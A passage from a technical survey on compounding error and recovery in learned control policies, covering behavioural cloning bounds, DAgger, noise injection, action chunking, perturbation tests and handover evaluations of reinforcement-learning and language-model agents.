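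These figures depend on strong assumptions. Any departure from the expert's action counts as a mistake, however harmless. The error rate has to hold for new episodes, not just the recorded ones. The figures also assume that the agent can never get back on course after a mistake, a worst case that many tasks don't come close to.

### When a mistake can be undone

Ross and colleagues describe how forgiving a task is with a recoverability constant, u. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

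Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π\*(s)) ≤ u

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected cost, up to the end of the episode, of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert act, and π\*(s) is the expert's choice in that state. On the number line, with a cost of 1 per step until arrival, one wrong step to the left adds 2 to the total, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step that undoes it, so u is 2. At the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as the number of steps remaining.

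If u is small, the extra cost is at most uTε. This follows from having the expert take over from the clone for the last step only, then for the last two, and so on until the expert controls the whole episode. Each stage replaces one more of the clone's actions with the expert's, and the expert controls every later step, so the expected cost changes by at most u times the probability that the two would have acted differently. Over all T stages, these changes add up to at most uTε. In the example, if each mistake adds at most 3 steps, the expected extra cost is at most 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3, compared with 37 when recovery is impossible.

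However, in this second bound ε is the error rate in the states that the clone itself reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. u describes how well the expert recovers, but the clone may not recover at all. Suppose a cloned driver errs 1 per cent of the time on the road but always errs on the grass beside it. An expert could steer back within three steps, so u is small, but the clone stays on the grass. Getting from 37 down to 3 requires a task that allows recovery and a policy that has learned how to recover. Behavioural cloning on perfect demonstrations does not ensure that the policy learns this.

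*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that agents trained by imitation drift because their actions determine what they observe next. It also warns that being able to recover within a single step is often a very strong requirement.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects the missing corrections by letting the learner make mistakes. In the first round, the expert acts and the algorithm trains a policy on the recordings. In each later round, the current policy acts, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm then trains the next policy on all the data collected so far. The expert can also take control for a fraction of the steps in the early rounds, when the policy is still poor.

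Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds (a number roughly proportional to the episode's length), at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the states that it reaches itself. This error rate is the ε in the uTε bound. But if the network can't represent a single policy that copies the expert in all the states collected, the error rate stays high.

DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off at any point. The policy was a linear rule that set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. A human expert supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With plain behavioural cloning, adding more of the expert's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. After five rounds, DAgger's policy almost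 never fell, and after 15 it never did. A policy trained with an earlier method, which gradually mixed new policies into the old one, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

In a second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of what to do next to one. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck because earlier policies got stuck and the expert labelled those states. It travelled about 2,980 of roughly 4,250 units per stage. This rose to 3,030 when the expert kept some control in the early rounds, perhaps because fewer of the recordings showed Mario stuck in the same place.

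The same idea is still used on harder systems. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that a clone's errors in controlling a plasma can grow exponentially when the clone trains only on the expert's trajectories. Keeping the clone's error low on its own trajectories limits this growth to polynomial.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

DAgger needs an expert who can label states on request, and it lets a half-trained policy control the machine. *DART* (2017) used an early form of noise injection, which avoids both problems by disturbing the demonstrator instead. Suppose the demonstrator is 9 steps right on the number line and random noise pushes it to 12. The demonstrator then steps left, which provides the example that the clone lacked.

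Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse a simple form of noise injection and identify two details that matter. The noise should affect the action the machine executes, but the recording should keep the action the demonstrator intended, or the clone will learn from noisy labels. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise, because noisy ones can drift from the expert's normal path, and a policy trained only on those may keep an error that no amount of extra data removes.

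Zhang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, one round of data collection is enough to prevent exponential error growth if the system and the policies are smooth and the expert recovers from disturbances. Injected noise moves the system furthest in the directions where the system amplifies errors, so the expert demonstrates the corrections that the clone needs most. In simulations with the HalfCheetah body, strong enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. With a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger or DART.

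Both remedies make a disruption test harder to interpret, as does leaving sticky actions on during training, because they expose the policy to the states that follow a mistake. If a policy trained with noise recovers from a push of similar size, it is doing something it already did in training.

### Does the error have to grow?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that behavioural cloning is less prone to compounding error than the quadratic bound suggests. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

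reward lost ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where R is the largest total reward an episode can give, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose between. The episode's length doesn't appear. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length and so does the loss, but only in proportion to it.

The earlier analysis counted mistakes step by step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. With a steady error rate of 1 per cent per step, that probability is 63 per cent over 100 steps and 87 per cent over 200. Their bound doesn't worsen with episode length, provided that the number of demonstrations and the range of policies stay the same. For the probability to remain at 63 per cent over 200 steps, the error rate must fall to 0.5 per cent. A clone that can't recover would then spend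 an expected 74 steps off course, double the 37 expected over 100 steps at 1 per cent. If the error rate stayed at 1 per cent, it would spend 114 of the 200 steps off course, about three times the 100-step figure.

The learner's range of policies must include the expert's, and one network must serve every step of the episode, as it does in almost all practical work. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, the range of policies grows with the episode's length, and the quadratic dependence on length returns. DAgger can then still help on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. With a shared network, Foster and colleagues show that no interactive method can improve on cloning in general, even on such tasks. They caution that their analysis may leave out practical complications, such as a network that cannot represent the expert.

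Their guarantee covers undisturbed performance and has little bearing on recovery. The clone does well because it rarely makes a first mistake, so it can satisfy the guarantee without having learned anything about what to do after one. An experimenter's push puts the clone in the same position as a mistake would.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for machines whose actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or angles. They prove that on some tasks, the clone's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. These tasks look easy, because the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades by itself. The result covers every learning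 method that uses only the expert's data and produces a smooth policy that is either deterministic or adds only random noise that doesn't depend on the state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system is the real one. A policy that did nothing would be safe on both, but it wouldn't match the expert's recorded actions. Any policy that matches them well will destabilise one of the systems, and small errors then grow exponentially. The arm with k = 0.1 is a much simpler example of the same kind of failure, because its data also don't show whether the feedback shrinks or enlarges deviations.

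Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of these tasks. Controllers that sent no commands or purely random ones made larger errors at first than the cloned policies, but these errors didn't build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. As with the oscillators on the real quadruped, a controller that ignored the state outperformed ones that responded to it.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they count errors differently. Foster and colleagues' bound is useful only if the clone chooses exactly the expert's action most of the time, which is feasible when the choice is between left and right. But if the expert turns a wheel by 12 degrees and the clone turns it by 12.001, their measure counts this as a complete mismatch. A deterministic clone will almost never match the exact number, so the bound becomes useless. The outcome then depends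 on whether small errors shrink or grow, which is determined by the physics and by how the policy responds to states outside its data.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses policies that round continuous actions to a limited set of values, as OpenVLA does by dividing each component of a movement into 256 bins. Rounding allows a policy to match the demonstrated actions exactly. The performance lost to rounding grows only polynomially with the episode's length, provided that the system is stable and the policy's choices don't change abruptly between neighbouring states.

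Not every continuous task is hard, despite the pessimistic result. Foster and colleagues found that episode length had no effect when they cloned a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues themselves prove that plain cloning works when the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, which noise injection roughly achieves. Their most pessimistic result is for unstable systems, where no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary trajectories can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

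### Action chunks

Most current robot policies also guard against drift by making decisions less often. They predict a short series of actions, called an action chunk, and execute part or all of it before using a new observation. If they execute chunks of ten actions in full, a 100-step task needs ten decisions instead of 100. If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of making at least one falls from 63 per cent to just under 10 per cent. This assumes that predicting ten actions is no more error-prone than predicting one, which is often untrue.

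Zhang and colleagues give a different reason, which doesn't need that assumption. Suppose a robot's mechanics and joint controllers shrink any deviation by a fifth at each step, but the cloned policy responds so badly that it triples the deviation each time it observes the robot's state. If it observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 3 × 0.8, or 2.4, per step. If it observes the state only every k steps and executes a chunk of k actions in between, the factor from one observation to the next is 3 × 0.8^k, which drops below 1 once k reaches 5. Their theorem has the same form, with a minimum chunk length that grows only with the logarithm of how bad the policy's response can be. The policy has to execute the whole chunk without a new observation, since predicting several actions and using only the first gives no such protection. The system also has to be stable by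 itself, because on an unstable system the deviation grows during the chunk as well.

Chunks delay the response to a disruption. Suppose an agent on the number line looks only before steps 1, 6, 11 and so on, and after step six an experimenter pushes it from 6 to 12. An agent that looks at every step turns round at once and reaches 10 on step eight. The chunked agent takes the four rightward steps it has already planned, reaches 16, and only then turns round, getting back to 10 on step 16. If the push had come one step earlier, just before a look, the chunked agent would have lost no time. An experimenter who always pushes at the same point in the chunk could therefore seriously overestimate or underestimate how quickly a policy reacts.

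In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) question whether chunking helps because it reduces the number of decisions. They compared it with delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. In their worst-case analysis, which assumes smooth, deterministic physics, a policy's error can grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps. With either chunks or delays of k steps, the bound is (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps and k = 10, that is 121 instead of about a million.

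They argue that a delay helps because an older observation predates the latest errors and so looks more like the training data. The table gives percentage success rates on sets of simulated manipulation tasks. In the last column, the policy uses a random delay at each step.

| Tasks | Current observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
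| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay works about as well as chunking, or better, so chunking's benefit there can't come mainly from making fewer decisions. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay does much worse than chunking, but random delays close most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues think this is because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays and benefits from combining them, much as an average of several forecasts tends to beat a single one.

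Policies do better with out-of-date observations. If a policy's own errors make the latest image misleading, an image from ten steps ago is safer. But after an experimenter's push, the older image shows a situation that no longer exists. The delay that protects a policy from its own small errors therefore slows its response to large disturbances from outside.

### Demonstrators who remember

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue instead that chunks help mostly because people use memory when they demonstrate. Someone opening a drawer may grip the handle, pause and then pull. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may pause indefinitely. Executing a long chunk carries it through the pause.

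To test this, they compared human demonstrations with those of scripted or trained experts that used no more history than the policy could see. The policies predicted 15 actions at a time, and the researchers varied how many of these they executed before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate number in all four simulated tasks. With the experts' demonstrations, success was highest when the policies took a new observation after every action, and it generally fell as they executed more actions between observations. In a furniture assembly task, the researchers then added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the scripted expert, and executing more actions between observations was again an advantage.

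They also tried to reduce compounding error directly in the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations, even a policy that copied the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time. With 200 or more, the amount of data had little effect on the best number of actions to execute at a time. Three rounds of a DAgger-like procedure, each adding 40 corrections, made more frequent observation slightly more favourable for policies that copied the memoryless expert, but made no noticeable difference for those that copied the other expert. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the corrections came from an expert with the same hidden pauses.

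Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with a memoryless expert and full information about the state, which seems to conflict with this result. But they used 50 or 100 demonstrations, and at that scale Zeng and colleagues also see an effect of compounding error. The most likely explanation is that chunks limit compounding error when data are scarce and mostly make up for missing memory when data are plentiful, though the evidence for the second claim comes from only a few tasks.

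If missing memory is the problem, giving the policy more past frames should make long chunks unnecessary. In the furniture task with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 per cent success, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame policy, which executed six actions at a time. Zeng and colleagues also tested two tasks on real two-armed robots: tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. The table shows success over 20 attempts.

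| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions per look | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With two frames, the robots did best when they looked least often, and with eight, when they looked most often. With only twenty attempts, the margins of error for the best two-frame and eight-frame policies overlap widely, so the improvement in the best score is uncertain. The reversal is more convincing because it appears in both tasks and matches the simulations. It suggests that frequent looking is useful even when nobody disturbs the robot, provided that the policy keeps a memory of what the robot was doing.

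### A mistake of known size

Success rates measured without disruptions don't distinguish a policy that rarely makes mistakes from one that recovers from them. Suppose one policy errs on 0.05 per cent of steps and never recovers, while another errs on 5 per cent of steps but recovers 99 times out of 100. Each has a 0.05 per cent chance per step of a fatal error, so both complete about 95 per cent of 100-step episodes. If an experimenter pushes each policy off course once, the first always fails and the second nearly always recovers. The push stands in for the agent's own mistakes, which vary in size and happen at unpredictable moments, and the experimenter knows its size and timing.

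Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, turned this into a measurement. Goyal added a small random error to one action of a simulated robot arm, usually about as large as the policy's typical error on demonstrations it had not trained on. Matched runs with and without the error then showed how far apart the two trajectories were after each step. In one version the arm replayed the rest of its planned actions, and in the other the policy looked again at every step, with the same random draws in both runs. Goyal fitted a rate λ to the logarithm of the gap:

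log(gap after j steps) ≈ α + λj

Here α reflects the initial size of the gap. The gap grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative.

Across twelve tasks, most open-loop measurements were too small or too uncertain to show whether errors grew or shrank. Among the rest, growth was more common, which casts doubt on the assumption that a robot's mechanics will absorb small errors during a chunk of actions. Giving the robot a new observation rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage. The growth also tended to come soon after the error, so a short measurement could greatly overestimate how far the arm would eventually stray.

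A push is still an imperfect substitute for an agent's own mistakes. The errors Goyal introduced had random directions and happened once per run, whereas a cloned policy may err in the same direction at every step, and most often in the states where it had the fewest demonstrations. A policy could therefore recover from every push an experimenter tries and still drift off course when undisturbed.

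## Agents handed control in unfamiliar states

A small push usually leaves an agent near states it would have visited anyway. A handover, in which the agent takes control partway through someone else's attempt, can put it much further from them. For example, a self-driving car that takes over from a human driver may start in a position or at a speed it would never have reached on its own. Two research groups have tested agents trained by reinforcement learning this way, one on an arcade game and the other on simulated walking robots. Many of the agents failed soon after taking over, but those failures are harder to interpret than they seem.

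### Taking over a game of Amidar

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used the Atari game Amidar. The player runs along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it crosses each of 88 line segments. Five enemies patrol the same grid, and touching one ends the episode. The agent was an improved form of DQN that chose its moves from the latest four frames. The game was deterministic and always began in the same state.

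Witty and colleagues divide the game's states into three groups. On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches from the normal start with more than some small probability. Off-policy states can be reached from that start, but only by playing some other way. Unreachable states are consistent with the rules, but no way of playing leads to them. For the agent that walks from 0 to 10 in unit steps, 5 is on-policy, 12 is off-policy and 4.5 is unreachable.

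The distinction between off-policy and unreachable states matters because an agent may succeed in an off-policy state from memory. Agents explore at random early in training, and the people who test them later may have no record of which states the agents visited. A table listing the best move for every reachable state would pass any off-policy test, but it would have no entry for an unreachable state.

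Three of the tests put the agent into off-policy states 100 to 900 steps into a game. In one, the agent played normally up to that point, and the researchers then forced 10 or 20 random actions before letting it continue. In the second, it took over from a different trained agent, and in the third, it took over from a person. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers took the handover states from 75 sequences of play longer than 1,000 steps.

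Since the latest handover came at step 900, a person had survived for at least 100 more steps from every human state, so survival was possible from all of them. It may not be possible from states reached by random actions, because those actions may move the player into an enemy's path. The enemies in this version of Amidar follow a fixed schedule, so at step 300 they are in the same places whoever has been playing. After a handover, only the player's position and the pattern of filled segments can be unfamiliar.

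In five other tests, the researchers altered the board before play began, which put the agent in unreachable states. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments, or started the player somewhere else. These tests don't disrupt an episode, since the agent has not yet acted.

The worst failures came on these altered boards. When segments were already filled in or the player started in a new place, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its score by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it at least as close to finishing the board. After the mid-game tests, episodes lasted longer and the agent predicted its own score better. The agent's standing still is evidence about generalisation to new boards more than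 about recovery.

Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of altered board to check whether the boards were simply harder. On four of the five kinds, these agents scored between 74 and 94 per cent of what the ordinary agent scored on the ordinary board. On the fifth, which had enemies removed, the separately trained agent scored only 14 per cent, so a low score there proves little. The researchers did not train separate agents for the mid-game states. A late handover also leaves fewer segments to fill, so a low score after one may not mean the agent played badly.

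Partly for this reason, they also measured how well the agent predicted its own future reward:

value error = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

v̂(s) is the network's estimate of the future reward from state s, and v_π(s) is the reward the agent can expect if it plays on from there. If the network predicts 20 and the agent collects 5, the error is 15. In ordinary play, the errors were small and spread evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated the reward.

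The errors were largest where the scores were lowest, which Witty and colleagues take as a sign that choosing good actions depends on judging value correctly. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because the error is the predicted value minus the reward collected. Even a network that predicted 20 in every state would have larger errors where it scored lower.

The most effective change they made to training was to begin every episode with 50 random actions. The resulting agent outscored the ordinary one in every condition and scored almost twice as much after human handovers and on the altered boards. The ordinary agent had therefore missed a good deal of the reward available after human handovers. Longer training raised the ordinary score but slightly reduced performance in unfamiliar states. These results all come from one game, and the abstract of the journal version, *Measuring and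 characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (2021), limits its conclusion to deep Q-networks, the family that DQN belongs to.

### A relay race between walking robots

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, designed a handover test to avoid states from which no agent could recover. In their relay evaluation, one agent, called the stranger, controls a simulated robot first, and an independently trained agent takes over partway through. The test uses a state only if it comes from one of the stranger's high-scoring runs, with enough steps left in the run to show that a competent controller could have carried on.

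Lan and colleagues used four bodies: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each body, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, for a total of 160 agents. The algorithms were SAC, PPO, TD3, and variants of PPO designed to withstand slightly false observations. Each agent made 200 runs as a "stranger", the agent that controls the robot before another takes over. The researchers kept each stranger's 100 best runs, sampled five states from each run, and let the other agents take over from those states. An agent failed if its robot fell within the next 500 steps.

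As a control, each stranger also continued from its own states. The table gives the percentage of falls in that control, and then the percentage when an agent took over from a stranger trained with the same algorithm.

| Body | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 → 38.0 | 0.6 → 60.5 | 3.9 → 81.6 | 0.1 → 77.0 |
| Walker | 0.8 → 26.9 | 0.3 → 36.9 | 0.0 → 70.1 | 0.6 → 76.2 |
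| Hopper | 0.4 → 32.6 | 0.5 → 19.8 | 0.9 → 56.5 | 0.0 → 39.5 |
| Ant | 0.6 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 | 1.3 → 3.8 |

PPO agents on the humanoid fell 3.9 per cent of the time when continuing from their own states and 81.6 per cent of the time when taking over from other PPO agents. These agents had the same body, reward and algorithm, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Falls were even more common in some handovers between algorithms, at 83.8 per cent when SAC agents took over from robust PPO agents and 96.2 per cent when TD3 agents did.

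Agents varied widely around these averages. The spread around SAC's 38.0 per cent is 34 points either way, so some agents coped well when they took over from certain others. The comparison between algorithms is also uneven, because SAC and TD3 trained for three million steps and PPO for one million. SAC might still have done better with equal training, because it rewards varied behaviour during training, which Lan and colleagues give as the reason for its lower failure rates.

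The body matters at least as much as the algorithm. On the ant, no combination of stranger and successor produced a failure rate above about 10 per cent, and most were below 5. But a four-legged robot is hard to tip over and might survive a clumsy takeover or even a replay, so these low rates don't show that the ant's agents had better feedback. Lan and colleagues did not run the control that would test this, which is to replay an agent's usual actions from the stranger's state.

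When SAC agents took over the humanoid from other SAC agents, 38 per cent fell within 500 steps, and most of these fell early, with 21 per cent falling within 50 steps and 31 per cent within 100. The simulator normally ends an episode when the humanoid's height leaves a set range, so the researchers let some simulations continue to check whether this rule was too strict. About 33 per cent of the handovers still earned less than 1,500 points, compared with a normal score of about 2,800. The researchers conclude that most of the robots that fell had no chance of a high score.

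The robots' movements suggested why takeovers are hard. Each SAC agent balanced the humanoid's upper body by holding it in one fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent taking over therefore had to move the robot from the previous agent's posture into its own without losing balance. The agents that succeeded did this and then ran in their usual way.

This resembles route tracking, except that the agent doesn't have to reach a particular posture at a particular time. It returns to its own running routine, which happens to produce the forward movement that is rewarded. Lan and colleagues welcome this, because an agent that runs faster than the stranger should run in its own way. But a successful takeover then can't show whether the agent is pursuing forward movement or just returning to its usual routine.

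Unlike the Amidar agent, SAC agents estimated less future reward when they were about to fail. Their estimates discount reward from later steps. On the humanoid, the estimate averaged 590 in the agent's own states, 305 in strangers' states from which the agent went on to succeed, and 103 in those from which it fell. The average of 305 was far too low, since the successful agents scored almost exactly as much as the strangers would have. On the hopper, the three averages were 363, 355 and 337, so a low estimate was a much weaker sign of failure.

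### Practice at finishing from odd places

To prepare SAC agents for unfamiliar states, Lan and colleagues first started some training episodes from states that other agents had reached. When these states came from one other agent, the humanoid's fall rate rose from 38.0 to 55.7 per cent, perhaps because the agent being trained overfitted to the other agent's runs. With states from eight other agents, the rate dropped to 11.4 per cent. Training that many extra agents takes a lot of computation, so the researchers turned to states the agent itself had visited earlier in training.

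In self-trajectory augmentation, about 90% of training episodes start from a state that the agent visited earlier in training. These episodes last only 100 steps, because most falls happen soon after the agent takes over. The remaining episodes start normally and can last the full 1,000 steps. A visited state qualifies as a starting point if the agent earned enough reward over the following 50 steps, which suggests that it was not already falling. The method draws five qualifying states at random and starts the episode from the one where the agent's network now predicts the least reward.

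The old states are useful because the agent's running style changes during training, and it may no longer be able to continue from positions it once handled well. On the humanoid, with the same three million steps of experience, the new method cut the rate of falls from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent after handovers from other SAC agents, and from 83.8 to 25.2 per cent after handovers from robust PPO agents. Scores from normal starts did not drop. On the hopper, the rate fell from 32.6 to 9.8 per cent with well-chosen settings, but other settings left it as high as 23.6 per cent.

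Two further comparisons help to explain the improvement. When the method picked old states at random instead of choosing the least promising of five, the humanoid's fall rate was still 19.7 per cent. When the agent kept learning from all its stored experience but never restarted from old states, the rate was 34.1 per cent. The agent had to practise continuing from old states, because seeing them again was not enough.

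Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, reached a similar conclusion with a method much like the 50 random actions in Amidar. Each training episode begins with an exploration phase of random length, and the agent learns only from what it does afterwards. In a maze of four rooms, adding this phase improved the agent's success on layouts it could not have encountered in training. An agent that kept exploring throughout its episodes saw more of the maze but learned less accurate values and did worse on new layouts.

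A small cross-shaped grid illustrates why ordinary training can go wrong. The agent has to move from the end of one arm to the centre, and each of the four training versions starts it on a different arm and has its own background colour. An agent that trains only on the best routes can solve all four by looking at the colour and ignoring its position. If it learned nothing else, moving it to another arm without changing the colour would make it walk the wrong way, even though it was responding to an observation at every step. Training from every arm in every colour makes the colour useless as a guide to which way to move.

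Changing where training starts is an older idea than testing handovers. According to *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that, under certain conditions, spreading starts more evenly over the possible states improves performance even from the original start. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), an agent trained with restarts from saved states cleared the maze in 78 of 96 attempts from normal starts on unseen Pac-Man mazes, while the untrained version cleared none. But the restarts have to be varied. Each set of saved states came from only two to five mazes, and the paper gives this narrow practice as the reason why success can be high in training but lower from normal starts.

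### Varied starts and pushes

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, connect varied starts directly to recovery. They trained very simple policies on standard simulated bodies. In the simplest, each motor command is a weighted sum of the robot's measurements, such as joint positions and speeds, plus a constant:

action = W × state + b

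where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. These linear policies did almost as well as neural networks on most of the bodies. On the walker, for example, one scored 5,234 against a published 5,594 for a network.

The standard tasks start every episode in nearly the same position, and Rajeswaran and colleagues call the resulting policies trajectory-centric, meaning that they worked only near the states they usually visited. The walker walked well from an upright start, but even a small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. A swimming robot couldn't turn back if the experimenters changed its heading.

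The researchers then changed the tasks. Some of the walker's training episodes began with it lying on the ground, and the swimmer began facing in random directions. They also adjusted the rewards, altered some of the physics, and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell. To test recovery, they pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second along the direction of travel and measured how far each robot got. Robots trained from varied starts travelled furthest. They did better than robots trained from narrow starts whose episodes also continued after a fall, so the varied starts themselves seem to have made a difference.

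None of these robots had been pushed during training, but some of the states that follow a push were familiar to them. A walker that falls over after a push is lying on the ground, where some of its training episodes began, so it already knows how to get up. This makes its recovery less surprising than the absence of pushes in training suggests. It is still a real recovery, because a robot that didn't respond to its position would have stayed down.

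### Memorised actions or a narrow range

Lan and colleagues suggest that agents that fall after a handover may have memorised a small set of actions for a limited number of states, without learning anything general about balance. These agents may instead be feedback controllers that work only within a narrow range. Suppose an agent on the number line steps towards 10 from anywhere between −2 and 15, and stands still everywhere else. If another agent hands over control at 20, this agent fails, and so does an agent that only replays memorised actions. Pushing each agent from 5 to 2 would distinguish them, because only the feedback controller would recover.

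For the walking robots, the evidence favours feedback that works only in a narrow range of states over memorised actions. The linear policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues had no memory and no clock, and every command depended on the robot's current state, so they could not have stored a sequence of actions. The robots still fell after small pushes. A fall therefore doesn't imply memorised actions, since a fixed set of weights can stabilise a robot near its usual gait and fail elsewhere. On the humanoid, SAC agents stayed upright in 62 per cent of handovers from other SAC agents by moving from an unfamiliar posture to their own. A memorised sequence would be unlikely to achieve this on a body that falls so easily.

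Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two failures that people often confuse. An overfitted policy fails on new samples of the conditions it trained under, while a policy under domain shift faces a different kind of condition. Agents that almost never fall from states they reach themselves but often fall from states reached by other agents mainly have a domain shift problem. The success of self-trajectory augmentation fits this explanation, because changing the starting states let the same algorithm, with the same amount of experience, handle a much wider range of states.

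The Amidar failures are harder to explain this way. Amidar requires no balance, every move has the same effect anywhere on the grid, and a wrong turn wastes only a few steps unless an enemy is near. An agent that had learned to head for the nearest unfilled segment would hardly be affected by a filled one elsewhere. Standing still suggests that the agent's choices depended on the exact appearance of familiar boards. Such dependence is closer to memorisation, although it doesn't require a fixed sequence of moves.

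More recent work on Atari games suggests another explanation, that agents use feedback from the wrong thing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) altered games in ways that should make them easier or leave them about as hard, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway. In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle. If the computer's paddle stops moving, they play worse, even though the ball is still visible. These agents respond to what they see, and they would probably cope with many disruptions as long as the computer's paddle still followed the ball.

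Delfosse and colleagues tested agents and people on 15 altered games. People scored higher on 13 of them than on the originals. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, so dependence on long, exactly timed sequences probably doesn't explain the drops. The results extend those from the altered Amidar boards to many more games and algorithms, but the study didn't repeat the handovers. Many of the alterations also change the rules, so they test more than recovery.

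### Handovers between language-model agents

The closest recent equivalent of relay evaluation uses language-model agents, which act by writing text commands. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) tested two versions of such an agent, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Each version continued from states it had reached itself and from states the other had reached. The tasks were household chores in a simulated home, such as cooking food and putting it on a table. Every handover took place exactly two actions from success, and the agent taking over had exactly two actions to finish.

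In rooms that neither version had seen in training, the version trained by reinforcement learning finished 15 of the 16 tasks it took over from the imitation-trained version and 95 of the 99 it had brought to that point itself, so it made almost no difference which version had produced the state. In rooms that did appear in training, it finished 11 of the 19 tasks it took over and 78 of the 98 it had started. The states it took over in these rooms were probably harder, not just unfamiliar, because the imitation-trained version also finished fewer tasks from them (32 per cent) than from the states the other version had reached (53 per cent).

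These results are far better than the humanoids', but the test is also much gentler. A successor with two actions left has no time to drift, and the household stays the same while the agent decides what to do. Sixteen states are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

In the unseen rooms, the imitation-trained version came within two actions of success in 13 per cent of attempts, against 83 per cent for the other version. In almost all its other attempts, it repeated actions that changed nothing until it ran out of steps. The text it received showed that nothing had changed, but it had not learned to respond by trying something else.

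Other handovers fail because the state looks finished. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents code that another agent had submitted as complete but that still failed some hidden tests. The new agents received the original request but no warning that anything was wrong. On one set of tasks, the success rates of five recent models were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started with untouched code.

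In relay evaluation, the successor only had to continue the work of an agent that was doing well, but here the earlier agent had failed and the successor had to find out how. The successor could still, in principle, undo the earlier changes and start again. Between 59 and 88 per cent of the failed attempts on these tasks ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, although the same agents passed most of those tests when they started from untouched code. They had the skill to correct the mistakes, but they treated the inherited work as mostly right and didn't check it against the request.

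## Robots whose world changes while they are moving

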